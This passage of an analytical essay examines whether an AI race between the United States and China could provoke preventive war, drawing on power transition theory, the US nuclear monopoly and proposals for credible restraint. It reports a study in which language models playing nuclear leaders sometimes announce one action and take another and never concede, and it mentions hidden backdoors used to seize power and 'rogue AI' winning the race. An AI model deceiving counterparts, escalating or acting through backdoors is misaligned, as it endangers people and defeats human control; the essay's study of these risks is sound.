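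Rivals might try to limit AI by agreement, as they have limited missiles. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that inspectors often could not tell civilian from military uses of AI without seeing military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Such standards could make some threats easier to see, but they would not limit how powerful civilian systems became.

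### Language models playing nuclear crises

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but researchers can simulate crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a planned action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. In some games, one state was a rising challenger and the other a declining leader.

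Payne reports that his games strongly support power transition theory. Rising powers took risks, and declining ones worried about appearing weak. In every power-transition game, he found reasoning about a brief window of opportunity and about acting before the balance shifted.

But the models' instructions had already suggested much of this reasoning, including the idea that a shift in power might justify taking risks. In one game Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The prompts that Payne published don't contain those words, but they include the line "This is your moment to challenge the established order" for the rising power, and a warning to the declining power that appearing weak will accelerate its decline.

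In reply to a broader version of this objection, Payne argues that the historical framing did not dictate the models' choices, because each model played both sides and the three behaved very differently under the same instructions. This reasonably defends his findings about differences between models, but it doesn't help much with power transition theory, because reasoning about windows of opportunity appeared in all the relevant games. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of strategic theory.

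Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, because it became much more willing to escalate when time was running out. This resembles the logic of preventive war. But the games with deadlines also described different crises, and in one, the players were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

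None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear threats or attacks. These results are a good reason not to rely on such models for advice in a crisis, but they are poor evidence about what human leaders would do. A better test of power transition theory would show the models how the balance of power was changing without telling them what it meant, and vary the speed of the change.

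### How far ahead the United States is

The United States leads China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led American models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

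A seven-month lead is small by the standards of economic growth, but it could matter if AI began to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automation makes this research ten times as fast. A country that reached that point seven months before its rival could make nearly six years' worth of ordinary progress in those seven months. But the rival might steal the system or copy the methods, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

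The American lead in chips looks larger. In a 2025 count of known AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. American export controls help maintain this gap, but Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take that decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Even so, Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales to China in its August 2026 revenue forecast.

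Adoption is harder to compare. About 22 percent of American firms reported using AI in a 2026 Census Bureau survey, while China's official internet agency counted more than 500 million people using generative AI in mid-2025. These figures count different things, and neither measures how much AI adds to military strength.

These figures are closest to the case in which the leader pulls away, but they don't show that it is doing so. It is also unclear whether China expects a sudden loss of power. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it is racing to superintelligence, though they think it could start if American leaders keep describing a race. For now, that weakens the case for expecting a preventive war soon, because a government is unlikely to attack over a shift it doesn't expect.

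The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

An incident channel could help a government explain that a cyberattack came from an AI system acting without permission, or ask whether a failed training run was sabotage. It would do less to ease the fear that the other side will later gain a much greater advantage and use it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States promise restraint, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises it to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. For a rival that expects to fall far behind, the channel would be reassuring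 only if it led to limits on AI, or promises about its use, that the leader could not easily abandon.

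## Whether dominance gained through AI would keep the peace

Some people who want the United States to win the AI race think a clear victory would make it easier for the country to make promises China would believe. They expect a dominant America to use its lead to reduce tensions. Their argument resembles Organski's and Gilpin's, but the dominant power they imagine would rule by different means from any earlier one.

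### The case for a commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a close race would be the most dangerous. With a lead of two months, the United States would have to rush through the period in which AI improves itself, for fear that China would finish first, but with two years it could stay ahead even if it stopped for six months to make sure it could control its systems. He doubts that a treaty could provide time for such a pause, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months.

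Once an American victory was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it would know it had lost. He models the deal on nuclear non-proliferation, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the bargain.

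He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, thanks to equipment that was 20 to 30 years ahead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. He may be right about who would win, but the war is an odd example of dominance keeping the peace, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait despite the coalition's advantage. It was also the first of the four wars that Monteiro counted against the United States as the only great power.

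Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would prefer a group of democracies to lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that they use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support them. He hoped this could bring about an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently hold the advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), though, he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

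*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats both men's views as versions of a "dominance doctrine", which it describes without endorsing. Holders of this doctrine believe that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing. They think the leader could eventually disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, and use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme so that nobody could ever catch up.

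Amadori and colleagues also point out that whoever controlled the system, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, could use it to overthrow the winning country's own government. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that an American project would have to keep its lead and avoid war with other countries while it was under way. They rate its risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier AI instead.

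The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, thinks Amodei's strategy would harm even American security. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that some scientists fear the race's winner would be "rogue AI itself" rather than a state.

### Which restraints on earlier leaders would remain

Organski, Gilpin and Kindleberger wrote about leading states that depended on people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI supplied labour, force and surveillance cheaply, several of their reasons for expecting a leading state to behave well would weaken.

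Organski thought the dominant power was satisfied because it had written the rules and gained the most from them. But the United States wrote the postwar rules when other countries could still refuse to join. If it suddenly became far stronger, it could get much more by rewriting them, which would make it dissatisfied in Powell's sense. An American government might still be content with the existing rules, but its position would no longer give it a reason to be content.

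Dependence on allies would restrain the leader at first. The United States needed allied bases and soldiers to contain the Soviet Union, and this gave its allies some influence over it. It also needs allies to build AI. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. If automated factories could reproduce this supply chain in America and machines could replace allied troops, most of that influence would disappear. Amodei's coalition would therefore have the most influence over its leading member before the lead was secure.

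Gilpin expected the rising cost of rule to stop a leader's expansion. In the earlier example, the empire stopped at five provinces, each yielding 10 a year. If drones and automated surveillance cut its costs by nine-tenths, the nth province would cost 0.2n instead of 2n, and expansion would stop when:

0.2n = 10, so n = 50

The empire would then keep 245 a year instead of 20. But AI would also make a province worth less if machines did most of the work at home, because foreign workers would add little. If a province yielded only 1, the empire would stop at five provinces again. Conquest might still be worthwhile for seizing minerals or getting rid of a rival's AI programme. And cheap policing would not protect the leader from a nuclear-armed state that refused to submit.

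The leader could give away goods that others want, such as new medicines or software, at almost no cost. This would be cheaper than providing the open markets and emergency loans that Kindleberger had in mind. However, the leader could also cut off any country that displeased it, which would make it closer to Snidal's coercive leader than to Kindleberger's benevolent one. If its own machines made most of what it needed, it would also lose less from a foreign depression and so have less reason to help.

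The possibility of being overtaken restrains the leading state, and the dominance doctrine removes that possibility altogether. If machines replaced workers, a challenger's larger population would matter much less, and the leader's growth might never slow the way Organski expected it to. Power transition theory would then predict lasting peace among the strongest states.

But leading states sometimes behave well because they expect to decline. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of great wars accept limits on their power partly to build institutions that will still serve them when they are weaker. A state that expected to stay dominant forever would not have this reason to accept limits.

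### Whether the lead would last

Most technological leads have not lasted. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the economy. Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, including synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

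Ding calls such inventions general-purpose technologies and finds that their full benefits take decades to arrive. For example, factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive. He considers AI another general-purpose technology, in which case a short head start may bring little advantage. If the leader spreads AI to another 5 percent of its economy each year, and a rival starts a year later but manages 7.5 percent a year, the rival will catch up at 15 percent after three years and then pull ahead. Ding doesn't assume that this rival would be China, which he thinks is better at producing research than at getting ordinary firms to use it.

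A lead in AI can also be lost through theft. Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their methods, or even a finished system, and then move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that AI, unlike electricity, could do the engineers' work itself, and that a government could use a new cyberweapon without modernising its whole economy. The second reply is stronger, since a few laboratories could build such a weapon in secret. But permanent dominance would take far more than one weapon, because the leader would have to produce and operate new forces on a huge scale. So far the evidence favours Ding, because most American firms don't yet use AI, although that could change quickly if AI began to remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

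If Ding is right, power will shift slowly enough for governments to adjust, which should make preventive war less likely. But Aschenbrenner's plan would be less likely to work, because the United States might never have the two-year lead he counts on, or the victory that would make China accept his terms.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 29 August 1949. Several prominent people proposed using the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country it didn't fully trust. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should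 threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet troops left Berlin and eastern Germany.

The US government never adopted these ideas, partly because the bomb was less useful than it seemed. A military committee led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and reported in May 1949 that the attack might destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong. President Truman said in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

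American officials also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. By Powell's reasoning, the officials' failure to foresee the shift in power may have helped keep the peace.

The American nuclear monopoly won few concessions from Moscow. It did not produce free elections in Poland or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. He didn't shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and he ended the blockade in May 1949, perhaps partly because he feared a war with a nuclear power. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he didn't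 want to look frightened.

The United States also offered the Soviet Union a deal, the Baruch Plan of June 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. It had little reason to rely on a promise that the United States could break while no other country had the bomb, and it had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Spies gave the design of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet scientists, who copied it for their first test.

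The Soviet Union rejected an offer much like Aschenbrenner's when America was the only nuclear power, which counts against his argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he admires, opened for signature in 1968, almost twenty years after the American monopoly ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together. It is at least as good an example of two armed rivals finding a common interest as of American dominance.

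Kugler and Organski argued that the United States held back before 1949 because a satisfied leader had no reason to attack. American leaders were content with their country's place in the world but far from content with Soviet control of eastern Europe. The Harmon report also gives a practical reason for their restraint, unrelated to satisfaction. The early 1950s are a better test. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 150, and the National Security Council still rejected preventive war as a policy. This fits Kugler and Organski's explanation well, although by then a Soviet counterattack could have devastated western Europe.

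Even so, the case offers limited reassurance about AI. Atomic bombs could destroy cities, but they could not find hidden laboratories, occupy a country or watch its people. The dominance Aschenbrenner describes would include all three abilities. American leaders may have held back in the 1940s because the bomb couldn't give them what they wanted, and a leader with superintelligence would not have that reason for restraint. They may instead have held back because they thought an unprovoked attack was wrong. The same belief might restrain a future government, but a rival would have to trust that it still held.

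### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy the rival's independence. They call one obstacle the *power shift problem*. A promise made today may be sincere and carry a heavy penalty for breaking it, but both the weight of that penalty and the temptation to break the promise will change once the United States is dominant. A trillion-dollar penalty might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

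They call the other obstacle the *type shift problem*. The people in charge may change, or power may change them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in every four-year term that Americans elect a government willing to exploit its dominance. Over five terms, the chance of at least one such government is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent

Waltz had the same worry about ordinary power, but a rival that AI had left unable to resist could not hold out until a better president took office.

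Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because an aggressive government would be at least as willing to spend it as a restrained one. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a preventive attack. A restrained government would spend 20 on reassurance to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would too, since it could still expect to gain 80. If reassurance cost 40, only the aggressive government would pay for it.

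A penalty that the United States suffered only if it broke its promise would work better, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. For leaders who break public promises, the usual penalties are lost votes and a damaged reputation. But American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries would have few ways left to punish a dominant America.

Patell and Guest don't think the task is hopeless. A real rival would be uncertain about much of this, so a promise can prevent a war even if the rival only partly believes it. Suppose China thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that America would get it first and a 90 percent chance that America would then use it to crush China. The chance of disaster is then 43 percent. If the harm to China would be 100 from disaster and 40 from a preventive war, it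 would do better to attack. If American promises reduced only the chance that America would use its advantage to crush China, from 90 to 70 percent, the chance of disaster would fall to 34 percent and China would do better to wait.

### Commitments that might help

The less demanding measures that Patell and Guest suggest would make an attack politically and technically harder to order. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, though models don't always obey these documents and a government could have the models retrained. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. That requirement would need careful wording, because a bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week, whereas an attack by machines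 could be over in a day. Such reforms might also backfire if other governments took them as a sign that the United States was about to acquire frightening new weapons.

The more ambitious measures would limit America's control over the decision. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. To avoid losing them, it would have to seize the chips and defeat its rival at the same time, which is harder than doing either alone. But the host would need to be willing to defy the strongest state in the world, and losing the chips would have to hurt a country that might by then be able to replace them quickly.

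Engineers might also build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. But each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool them, so Patell and Guest think a simpler rule might be easier to agree on, such as requiring missiles to switch themselves off when they enter a particular country's airspace. A missile would only need to track its location. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the United States had no large stock of ordinary missiles and that its AI was not designing new ones.

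A third idea is an automatic penalty, such as a device that cuts power to military data centres if it detects an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A dominant United States could ignore a legal penalty even more easily, so only a physical device that it couldn't disable would be convincing. Few governments would install one, since a false alarm or an enemy hacker could set it off.

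Timing may matter as much as the choice of measure. Aschenbrenner would make his offer once the United States was sure to win, when China could no longer punish it for breaking its word. China would have to decide whether to sabotage the American project before then, without knowing whether the offer would come. An agreement reached earlier, while each side could still hurt the other, would be easier to trust. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to last only until the rival catches up or finds some other source of security. China could therefore accept a temporary American lead more easily than the permanent one that the dominance doctrine predicts.
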